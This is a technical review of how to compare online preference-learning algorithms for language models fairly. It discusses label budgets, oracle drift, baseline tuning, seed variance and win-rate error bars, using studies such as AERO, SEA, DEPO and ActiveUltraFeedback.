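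A little on-policy data also helped in the newer study. With high-quality winning responses, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when policy-written losing responses made up 10% of the data. With poor winning responses, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. However, the score on TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points in the high-quality case.

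Some algorithms sample from the policy during training but can't explore. Pan and colleagues show that if the winning responses are fixed in advance and the policy writes only the losing ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners. In their test on UltraFeedback, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8. Such an algorithm never learns that one of its own responses is better than the recorded one, so it should not count as a test of exploration.

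The best mixture may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared all four sequences of recorded and on-policy data over two rounds and concluded that recorded data are more effective early in training and on-policy data later. This would make sense if the recorded data include good responses that the starting policy rarely produces. But *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from using the starting policy's responses to add variety. After three rounds, pairing two responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% when one response came from the previous round's policy and the other from the starting policy. The average rewards differed much more, at 0.21 and −2.63 respectively.

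Because algorithms respond differently to these choices, an experiment that uses only one kind of data may favour the algorithms that do best on that kind. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by treating the data as a hyperparameter. Each algorithm could train on the recorded responses, the best and worst of six responses from the starting policy, or two of those six chosen at random, with or without extra fine-tuning on the winning responses first. DPO sometimes did better on the random pairs than on the best-and-worst pairs, so using best-and-worst pairs by default can put a baseline at a disadvantage, even though they seem like the more favourable choice.

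### Practical checks

The largest probability ratio is almost impossible to measure by sampling. In the three-response example, a sample of 30 pairs would miss the third response about 30% of the time. Response length adds to the difficulty. If the starting policy's own responses have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the recorded ones −1.5, a recorded response of 100 tokens is about $e^{100}$ times less likely than one of the policy's own. The average log-probability per token is therefore more useful. A large difference in this average between recorded and newly sampled responses shows that the dataset is far from the starting policy, and that an offline baseline may need fine-tuning on the recorded responses first.

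If the source's probabilities are known, the weights from Ackermann and colleagues' formula also show how many of the recorded pairs remain useful for a given policy. The effective number of pairs is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For 1,000 pairs in the three-response example, the expected values are roughly:

| Share of third response | KL divergence | Largest ratio | Effective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
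| 2% (starting policy) | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 27% | 0.5 | 14 | 54 |
| 100% | 3.9 | 50 | 0.4 |

When the probabilities are unknown, an experimenter can compare features instead. Two paraphrases may have very different probabilities but nearly the same features, so a response can count as covered even if its exact wording never appears in the dataset. Kim and colleagues define coverage this way using the covariance of a model's features. Their constant is the largest ratio, in any direction of the feature space, of the variance of the policy's responses to the variance of the recorded ones. A value of 20 means that the policy's responses have 20 times the variance of the recorded ones in some direction, so the dataset contains little information about that direction.

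Zhang and colleagues measure how widely the collected pairs are spread. They average a language model's internal features over each response, subtract one response's features from the other's, and add up the outer products of these differences in a matrix $\Sigma$. The effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

If the differences are spread evenly over two of four directions, the effective dimension is 2. Their published values are inconsistent, so they are not a reliable standard for other experiments. For ordinary online DPO, they report an effective dimension equal to 73% of the total, with 69% of the variation in the top ten directions. With that much variation in ten directions, the effective dimension can be at most 21, or 4% of the 512 dimensions they used. The measure also increases with any kind of variety, including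 nonsense, so it should be used alongside a comparison with the policy's own responses. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity between the two responses in a pair, but this can't replace that comparison either, because the two responses can be very different from each other while both are unlike anything the policy writes.

The most important check is whether the oracle stays accurate as policies drift. An experimenter can test this without training any policies. With UltraFeedback, they can fit the oracle to responses from 12 of the 17 models and test it on pairs from the other five. If accuracy is much lower than on held-out pairs from the original 12, the oracle will probably also be inaccurate on responses from new policies. Leaving out the strongest models imitates training better, since policies are supposed to improve.

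A direct check uses a pilot run of the algorithm expected to move furthest. The experimenter saves the policy at three KL divergences, such as 2, 10 and 30, samples 300 pairs from each, and pays people to label them. If the oracle's accuracy is around 70%, the estimate at each distance has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. With Tang and colleagues' 64 pairs per point, the standard error would be 5.7 points, which is too imprecise to detect a moderate decline. Two people should label at least some of the same pairs. If their agreement falls as much as the oracle's accuracy, the later pairs are probably just harder. If only the oracle's accuracy falls, the experimenter can refit the oracle with the labelled pairs added to its training data, or limit the comparison to KL divergences at which it was still accurate.

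## Running the comparison with equal label budgets

Once the oracle has passed these checks, the experimenter can run the algorithms against each other. Every algorithm should get the same number of labels, and as little else as possible should differ between them. A reasonable protocol is:

1. Use the same starting model, prompts and oracle for every algorithm. Keep two sets of prompts out of training, one for tuning and one for the final test.
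2. Set the label budget in advance, and count every judgement an algorithm gets from the oracle, including any it uses to rank candidates.
3. Give every algorithm, including the baselines, the same number of tuning runs.
4. Train each algorithm several times with different random seeds.
5. Save the policy at the same label counts in every run, and plot win rate against labels used.
6. For each saved policy, also report its KL divergence from the starting policy, the number of updates, the number of responses generated and the GPU time.

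### Four algorithms on 200,000 private prompts

Asghari and colleagues took 202,000 prompts from an internal Google DeepMind collection, covering writing, coding, maths, science and much else. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. The starting policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning, and a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied one label per prompt, in batches of 64. They compared four algorithms:

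- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on the starting policy's responses, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF repeats that process every 400 batches. Each time, it retrains both models from scratch on all the labels so far, and the new policy writes the next responses.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. It generates 16 responses to each prompt and requests a label for two of them, chosen at random.
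- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. It requests a label for the pair on which the networks' predicted preferences vary most.

One prompt was an instruction to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral". The reward model would learn almost nothing from a label on the first pair.

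The win rate was the probability the simulator assigned to the trained policy's response being preferred to the starting policy's, averaged over the 1,000 test prompts. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Periodic RLHF could not have improved on offline RLHF with so few labels, because the two are the same until periodic RLHF's first update, which comes after 25,600 labels.

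The tenfold gain may not come entirely from better labels. Online RLHF and information-directed exploration train the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while offline RLHF uses random pairs. The two online algorithms also use what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another, the usual training signals are +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The nudge adds a small positive number to both, so a nudge of 0.01 would give +0.21 and −0.19. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed.

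Neither change requires extra labels, so an experimenter could add both to offline RLHF and see how much of the gap remains. Asghari and colleagues refined each algorithm by trial and error, so they may have tried something similar, but they don't report this test.

The offline baseline also has an advantage because it keeps whichever of about 20 saved policies has the highest win rate on the tuning prompts. Measuring these win rates with human labellers would take about 20,000 extra judgements, as many as information-directed exploration used for training.

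### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their algorithm would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. They fitted the following curve to each algorithm's win rates, where $n$ is the number of labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and $b$ controls how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ labels chosen by exploration. The gain, which is that number divided by $n$, is proportional to $n^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ is the exploring algorithm's $b$ divided by the offline algorithm's.

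The paper does not give $\rho$, but its headline figures imply $\rho \approx 2.2$. The gain has to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, a 50-fold increase in labels, so $50^{\rho-1} = 100$. If $\rho$ were 1.9, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 340-fold, and at 2.5 it would be about 3,500-fold.

Small errors in the win rates can change $\rho$ by this much. Suppose that offline RLHF's win rate rises from 60% at 20,000 labels to 65% at 200,000, and that these two points determine its curve. If the first win rate were really 59%, the offline curve would be steeper and the projected gain would fall from 1,000-fold to about 260-fold. (These win rates are invented. A fit to many points would be less sensitive, but errors shared by all the points would remain.)

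When the offline curve is this flat, small changes in win rate have a large effect on even the measured gain. In the same example, raising the offline win rate at 200,000 labels by 1 point would reduce a tenfold gain to about sixfold, and lowering it by 1 point would increase the gain to about sixteenfold. Asghari and colleagues mention no repeated seeds or error bars, so it is hard to say how precise the tenfold figure is.

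The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to 1 billion and assumes that win rates can approach 100%, which some prompts make impossible. If 10% of prompts ask for a one-word answer that the starting policy already gets right, the win rate on those prompts stays at about 50% and the overall win rate cannot exceed 95%. Both algorithms would then level off, and the formula would no longer describe either of them. The thousandfold gain depends mostly on the choice of curve, unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, although with uncertainty.

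### AERO and its baselines

Singhal and colleagues compared their algorithm, AERO, with three others on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. All four algorithms generated new responses, and a deterministic reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, supplied the labels. The starting models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with three seeds each, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one.

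The simplest baseline, online DPO, samples two responses from the current policy and has the oracle label them. It does not select pairs for how informative they are.

SEA, from Liu and colleagues, generates 20 responses to each prompt and keeps an ensemble of 20 small reward models. It pairs the response that a randomly chosen model scores highest with the response for which the ensemble's predictions vary most. After an initial period, about 70% of the pairs used to train the policy have oracle labels, and the ensemble labels the rest. In Liu and colleagues' own test, on 50,000 Reddit posts, SEA needed a fifth to a half as many labels as the methods it was compared with.

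AERO chooses pairs for the oracle in much the same way, but it selects the prompts by how much its 20 reward models disagree. Each model votes for the response it scores highest. The entropy of the votes is 0 if all 20 models agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses. AERO splits each batch of 128 prompts at the entropy that best separates high disagreement from low, then sends the high group to the oracle. The ensemble labels the other prompts. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of those labels against the oracle's, and 76.4% matched.

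The third baseline, COPO, adds a bonus to the DPO loss for responses unlike earlier ones. Long responses rarely repeat exactly, so COPO estimates counts with random coin flips. Each time a response appears, the algorithm pairs it with a new set of flips, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict them. After $m$ appearances, the best prediction is the average of $m$ flips, whose expected square is $1/m$. Outputs near zero therefore indicate familiar responses, and the network can generalise to similar ones.

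In the main comparison, which covered roughly the first 30,000 labels, AERO had the highest win rate for most of training on both small models. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its win rate against the starting model was 57% to 58% at about 5,500 labels, 61% to 62% at 11,000 and 64% to 65% at 27,000, depending on the seed. The next table shows the final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of labels in brackets and standard errors where there were three seeds.

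| Method | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.1 | 10.1 | 29.7 |
| Online DPO | 8.8 (64,000) | 12.9 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |
| COPO, adapted | 11.1 ± 0.5 (64,000) | 12.5 ± 0.4 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
| SEA | 11.5 ± 0.5 (45,300) | 14.2 ± 0.2 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| AERO | 11.7 ± 0.4 (27,300) | 15.3 ± 0.4 (31,500) | 44.4 (18,300) |

On the two Llama models, AERO and SEA reached almost identical final scores, but AERO used about a third fewer labels.

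### Which resource to hold equal

An algorithm can look better on a plot of win rate against labels by making more updates per label. Online DPO uses 128 labels for each update, while AERO averages about 55 on the 1-billion-parameter model. After 27,000 labels each, AERO has made about 500 updates and online DPO about 210.

Singhal and colleagues' own tests suggest that this matters a lot. Instead of using AERO's adaptive threshold, they sent a fixed share of prompts to the oracle, always choosing those with the most disagreement. The fixed-share results come from one seed, while the AERO row gives the range over three seeds.

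| Share sent to the oracle | Labels after 100 updates | Win rate | Labels after 500 updates | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,800 | 57.8% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 3,900 | 59.9% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| AERO, about 46% | 5,200–5,700 | 56.7–58.2% | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 8,400 | 58.9% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

After the same number of updates, the win rates differ by at most about 3 points, and sending more prompts to the oracle does not consistently raise them. When win rate is plotted against labels, the 15% rule looks far better than AERO, reaching a higher win rate with well under half the labels. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that lower shares can be more efficient, but defend the adaptive threshold as a way to avoid searching for the right share in every new setting.

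Choosing prompts still has some value, since AERO beat random selection. But the table suggests much of AERO's lead over online DPO could come from updating more often per label. A useful baseline would be online DPO with about 55 labels per update, plus labels from its own reward model for the other prompts. Plotting KL divergence would also help, because a policy that has had more updates may simply have moved further from its starting point.

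In the 8-billion-parameter run, AERO's lead over SEA depends on whether the two methods are compared at equal labels or equal updates. At 18,300 labels each, AERO scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and SEA scored 42.1. After 300 updates each, both scored 44.4.

Equal compute gives another ordering. These totals are for all three seeds of the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Labels | Responses generated | GPU-hours |
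|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 192,000 | 384,000 | 67 |
| COPO, adapted | 192,000 | 576,000 | 100 |
| SEA | 135,900 | 3,840,000 | 170 |
| AERO | 81,800 | 3,840,000 | 160 |

At equal compute, online DPO had the higher win rate for about the first 12 GPU-hours of each run, after which AERO overtook it. Whether to compare the methods by compute or by labels depends on the price of each. AERO used 93 more GPU-hours than online DPO and 110,200 fewer labels. If a GPU-hour costs \$2 and a human label costs 50 cents, AERO adds \$186 in compute costs and saves about \$55,000 in labels. If a reward model supplies the labels for almost nothing, online DPO is a sensible choice for short runs.

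Asghari and colleagues' algorithm also generates more responses per label: roughly 32, from their description, compared with about four for offline RLHF. But it needs 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, fewer than the 800,000 that offline RLHF needs for 200,000 labels, so using fewer labels does not seem to require more generation overall.

The ranking can also depend on whether the score measures responses during training or the final policy. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing pairs. Pairing two responses that the reward models rated highly gave the best responses during training, which matters when real users read them. Pairing one highly rated response with another that was informative to compare it with produced the best final policy. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave the worst responses during training, but a better final policy than pairing two highly rated responses.

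### Tuning and adapting the baselines

Researchers usually know their own algorithm better than its rivals, so it is easy to tune them unequally by mistake. Liu and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ for IPO, but used the settings recommended in the original papers for two rival exploration methods, APL and XPO. APL, which looks for informative pairs using the policy's own uncertainty, needed many fewer labels than plain online DPO at 1 billion parameters but performed almost the same at 6.9 billion. XPO ended slightly ahead of online DPO at 1 billion and behind it at larger sizes. These differences between sizes may reflect how the algorithms scale, or settings that suited one size better than another. A small search at every size would help distinguish the two explanations.

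Adapting a baseline to a new set-up can weaken it more than poor tuning can. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) introduced COPO and trained it in three large rounds. In each round, a small reward model ranked one new response together with the two recorded responses to the same UltraFeedback prompt, and COPO trained on the best and worst. Singhal and colleagues discarded the recorded responses because their other algorithms did not use them. Their version samples three new responses, uses an ensemble to choose two, and gets a single label from the oracle. This makes the label counts comparable, but it removes a source of good responses that the original had.

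They also trained the counting network only once, on 5,000 responses from the starting policy. A kind of response can therefore still get a bonus for being new after the policy has produced it thousands of times. A version that kept updating the network did slightly worse.

COPO's ranking against online DPO changed with the set-up. The original paper reports that, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COPO scored 35.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 33.2. Singhal and colleagues tested an adapted version of COPO with the same starting model, and it scored 38.9 to online DPO's 40.5. Their result is a fair measure of the adapted algorithm but weak evidence against the original. One remedy is to reproduce a baseline's published result before modifying the baseline, then report the effect of each change.

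### Exploration bonuses and small leads

XPO comes from Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. It adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the starting policy, which pushes the policy towards responses it would not normally write. The argument for doing this is a proof that online DPO can take exponentially long to find a good response that the starting policy rarely gives. In an example with two possible responses, online DPO has a substantial chance of staying well short of the best policy for up to

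$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds, with one labelled pair per round. At $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 134,000 labels. But Singhal and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, for which the formula gives fewer than two. At that setting, the proof provides no reason to expect online DPO to do badly with a budget of thousands of labels.

In *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of labels existing online algorithms need grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, which is a problem for questions with clear right answers. Their algorithm, POPO, needs a number that grows only polynomially.

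In *Data-dependent Exploration*, Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithm, DEPO, with online DPO, XPO and POPO. DEPO gives a larger bonus to pairs that differ in ways earlier comparisons have not covered. If earlier pairs varied mostly in length, for example, a new pair that differs in tone gets a larger bonus than one that differs in length. The bonus calculation is almost the same as the one APO uses to find uncertain pairs.

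All four algorithms started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran for three rounds of training on UltraFeedback prompts, with the same 8-billion-parameter reward model serving as the oracle. The next table shows the final win rates against the starting model, measured by that oracle.

| Method | Held-out prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
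| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 91.6 ± 0.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |

DEPO came first on both sets but saved only a modest share of labels. On the held-out prompts, its win rate was 68.9% after two rounds and 74.1% after three. A straight line between these points reaches online DPO's final 72.5% after about 2.7 rounds. If every round used the same number of labels, DEPO saved about 10% of them. The same calculation for the AlpacaEval prompts gives 16%. These estimates are rough because there are only three points per algorithm, but both savings are far smaller than a tenfold gain.

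The two papers used different baselines, which probably explains part of the contrast. Asghari and colleagues measured their gain against offline RLHF, while even the weakest baseline in Zhang and colleagues' comparison trained on its own responses. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret a claim that an algorithm is "ten times more efficient".

### The precision of a win rate

When each test comparison gives a win or a loss, the standard error of the win rate $w$ on $n$ prompts is

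$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either side. If two algorithms are tested on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, their win rates would have to differ by about 4.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The difference in an online comparison is often smaller than that.

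Averaging a simulator's preference probabilities, as Asghari and colleagues did, reduces this error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging them cuts the variance by two thirds, which would reduce the standard error on 1,000 prompts from 1.6 points to 0.9.

Testing both algorithms on the same prompts helps again, because they tend to do well and badly in the same places. Miller recommends subtracting one algorithm's score from the other's on each prompt and calculating the standard error of these differences:

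$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both standard errors are 0.9 points, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points when $r = 0$ and 0.9 points when $r = 0.5$.

These formulas treat prompts as independent, but test prompts from the same HH-RLHF conversation are not independent, so the experimenter should cluster the standard error by conversation. Miller found that clustering related questions this way tripled the standard error on one reading test.

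Part of the remaining noise comes from the responses, since a policy that samples its answers can give a good or a poor one to the same prompt. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that this noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions when models were compared on the same questions. Generating several responses per prompt is therefore often worthwhile. In one example, comparing two training runs task by task on 500 coding tasks gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each run over five consecutive saved models raised the lead to 3.5.

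A smooth training curve can be misleading. If every point on the curve uses the same 1,000 prompts, and those prompts happen to suit one algorithm, that algorithm's whole curve will be too high. Wang points out that plotting more points cannot reveal this error. The experimenter has to calculate it from the variation between prompts.

### What repeated seeds add

Standard errors computed over test prompts measure how precisely an experimenter has evaluated one trained policy, but not how much the results would vary if the same algorithm were trained again. The random seed affects which responses the policy samples, and in an online run those responses determine later labels, so small early differences can grow.

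*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured run-to-run variation by repeating the same training with only the seed changed. The seed set the initial values of some trainable weights and the order of the data. The results varied about twice as much as expected from the usual sampling error. Even a fixed seed may not give identical results, so Melikidze and colleagues ran five different seeds and five repeats of a single seed.

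Two methods can rank differently on a single seed than on an average over several. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with two different reward objectives, using three seeds for each. Across the three seeds, one measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the first objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the second. The second has the higher average, 0.084 against 0.029, but running only the third seed would have put the first ahead.

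Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning have known about this for years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. It also describes later work by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari games, in which comparing averages from five runs made a useless change look beneficial about half the time. This is roughly what one would expect without error bars, since one of two equally good algorithms will almost always have the higher average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend discarding the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging, but three seeds are too few for this.

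Extra seeds and extra test prompts reduce different errors. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, and the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of $e$, the standard error of the average over $k$ seeds is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{k} + e^2}$$

If $s$ is 2 points and $e$ is 0.9, one seed gives a standard error of 2.2 points and three seeds give 1.5. One seed with ten times as many test prompts still gives 2.0. The $e$ term does not shrink with more seeds, because every seed uses the same test prompts.

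Three seeds are still too few to estimate the spread between runs reliably, so a 95% confidence interval for one algorithm's average extends 4.3 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 2. AERO's clearest lead over SEA on AlpacaEval 2 was with the Qwen model, where it scored 15.3 ± 0.4 against SEA's 14.2 ± 0.2. This gap of about 2.5 standard errors would be significant with many seeds but is not with three. AERO used fewer labels, so a tie would still count in its favour.

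Papers also need to define the number after ±. DEPO leads POPO by 0.9 points on the held-out prompts. That lead is only 1.2 times the standard error of the difference if the ± figures are standard errors, but 2.1 times if they are standard deviations over three seeds.

Using the same seeds for every algorithm makes better use of a small number of runs, because the experimenter can compare runs that received the prompts in the same order. Singhal and colleagues did this when they replaced AERO's prompt selection with random selection, and AERO had the larger area under its curve in all three pairs of runs. This would happen one time in eight if the two versions were equally good, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. With six pairs, AERO would win all of them by chance only one time in 64.

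For large models, even three seeds may take too much compute. An experimenter can run most of the seeds on a small model, as Singhal and colleagues did, and use the spread in the results as a rough error bar for a single large run. This assumes that training is about as variable at both sizes. A second seed for each of the two leading algorithms on the large model would be at least a basic check, and is probably a better use of compute than adding a fifth algorithm with one seed.

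## Checking whether the ranking holds on other data and with human judges

Repeating a comparison with new seeds shows whether a lead is bigger than chance, but every repeat uses the same prompts, training loss and oracle. Changing any of these can change the winner. Tang and colleagues found that training on shuffled online data produced a much weaker policy on three datasets, but the effect was far smaller on Arena. Anyone recommending an algorithm for general use therefore has to test it on other data and, at some point, have people judge the results.

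### Nine ways to choose a pair

Melikidze and colleagues varied the prompts and the training loss but kept the judge fixed. The 30 models in their ActiveUltraFeedback pool range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The judge, Qwen3-235B, is one of them, so it also scored its own responses. Its rating for each quality was an average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it assigned to each, so an even split between 4 and 5 would give 4.5. In a test on about 60,000 pairs, this scoring eliminated ties.

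Each selection method then picked one pair of responses per prompt. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with DPO and averaged the change in its scores on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), IFEval (precise instructions), TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and measured the change in accuracy on RewardBench 2. The table shows the results for UltraFeedback prompts.

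| Method | Pair it picks | Responses judged per prompt | Average score gap | Change after DPO | Change in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | Best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 4 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response, and a 0.6-billion one's | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
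| InfoMax | The pair with the least certain outcome | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that might be the best | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest choice, and its toughest rival | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | One that might be the best, and one that might be the worst | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

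Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) uses an ensemble of reward models to give each response a lower and an upper estimate of its reward. It draws a random number between the two estimates for each response and picks the response with the highest number, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. Ordinary double Thompson sampling picks the response with the highest number both times.

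The score gap explains much of the difference between methods in the DPO column. InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, which come from research on dueling bandits, picked pairs of responses that were close in quality, and all three did worse than random selection. Training with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB also produced a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs.

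DeltaQwen had the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. It needs no judge because it assumes the larger model's response is better. Every pair comes from the same two models, so a reward model may learn to recognise which model wrote a response, which would help little on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety in the pairs.

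### Other prompts and other losses

The researchers repeated the experiment with 80,000 prompts from a Skywork dataset, 140,000 from Skywork and UltraFeedback combined, and 272,000 from Tülu 3. With DPO, the broad order was the same on all four sets, including the original. The four methods that seek a wide gap beat random selection, which beat the three bandit methods. The order among the top four varied more, with DeltaQwen first on three sets and MaxMin first on the other. DRTS beat DeltaUCB on two sets and lost to it on the other two. DeltaQwen's reward model ranked last on every set.

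Changing the training loss had a larger effect. The next table shows the average benchmark gain on UltraFeedback prompts with DPO, IPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.151 | +0.148 |
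| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DeltaQwen fell from first place with DPO to seventh with IPO and sixth with SimPO. DRTS stayed at or near the top, but its lead over random selection shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. Repeating SimPO training with five seeds gave results with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the SimPO lead could easily be chance.

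Much of this reshuffling comes from AlpacaEval 2, where gains reached 0.57, compared with at most 0.19 on the other three benchmarks. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS has the highest average gain with all three losses (0.083, 0.064 and 0.070), although only narrowly with IPO. Random selection gains 0.036, 0.027 and 0.057. The most extreme case is double Thompson sampling with SimPO, which gained 0.103 on average across all four benchmarks but scored an average of 0.041 below the starting model on the three without AlpacaEval 2.

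The reported gains for the new methods are probably a little high. Over five new seeds with DPO, DRTS averaged 0.114 instead of 0.127, and DeltaUCB averaged 0.101 instead of 0.120. The original figures are two to three standard deviations above these averages. One likely reason is that the researchers tried 12 settings for each method that uses the ensemble and kept the one that did best on the benchmarks, while random selection had no settings to tune. The gap between DRTS and random selection with DPO is too large for this tuning to explain. In reward modelling, however, the gap nearly disappears, since DRTS averaged 0.277 over the five seeds, almost exactly what random selection scored.

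### What a dataset can show about exploration

ActiveUltraFeedback evaluates a selection method only by the dataset it produces. Double Thompson sampling picked two high-scoring responses, as its designers intended, with average scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5. DPO learns little from such pairs, but they helped the reward model in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, so the method's poor result in ActiveUltraFeedback is weak evidence against using it online.

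A good result may not carry over to online training either. DRTS needs a pool that contains both good and bad responses. Its gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017 when Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, but only to 0.090 when they used the five largest and five smallest. An online algorithm samples all its candidates from one policy, so they probably resemble the pool of large models more than the mixed one.

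*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a real online loop. Its algorithm, active preference learning (APL), picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in DPO's implied reward. The paper compared APL with random selection on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using four policies of up to 7 billion parameters and oracles ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. APL had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each round of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long.

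APL did have one advantage on the harmlessness prompts, where random selection sometimes severely degraded Gemma-2B, one of the four policies. With one oracle, Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy changed by an average of −9.6 percentage points (standard deviation 15.9) under random selection and +0.1 (standard deviation 0.4) under APL. The differences were much smaller for stronger starting models.

These results fit the explanation that on-policy responses are too similar for searching for wide gaps between them to help much. They don't rule out other kinds of exploration, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which relies on the policy's own estimate of the gap. AERO and the algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* instead look for disagreement within an ensemble.

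### Changing the data or changing the algorithm

An experimenter with limited compute must choose between testing more datasets and testing more algorithms. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the best-known comparison of the two, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets and averaged its scores in six areas, including reasoning, coding and safety. The starting model scored 56.8. After training, the average ranged from 51.5 with Arena's 2024 votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback.

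On five of the datasets, they also fitted a reward model to the same pairs and trained the policy with PPO, which makes this a test of online sampling. PPO's average score was higher than DPO's on all five, by a mean of 0.7 points, and the datasets ranked in the same order with both algorithms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reports that PPO has this advantage only when it is carefully tuned.

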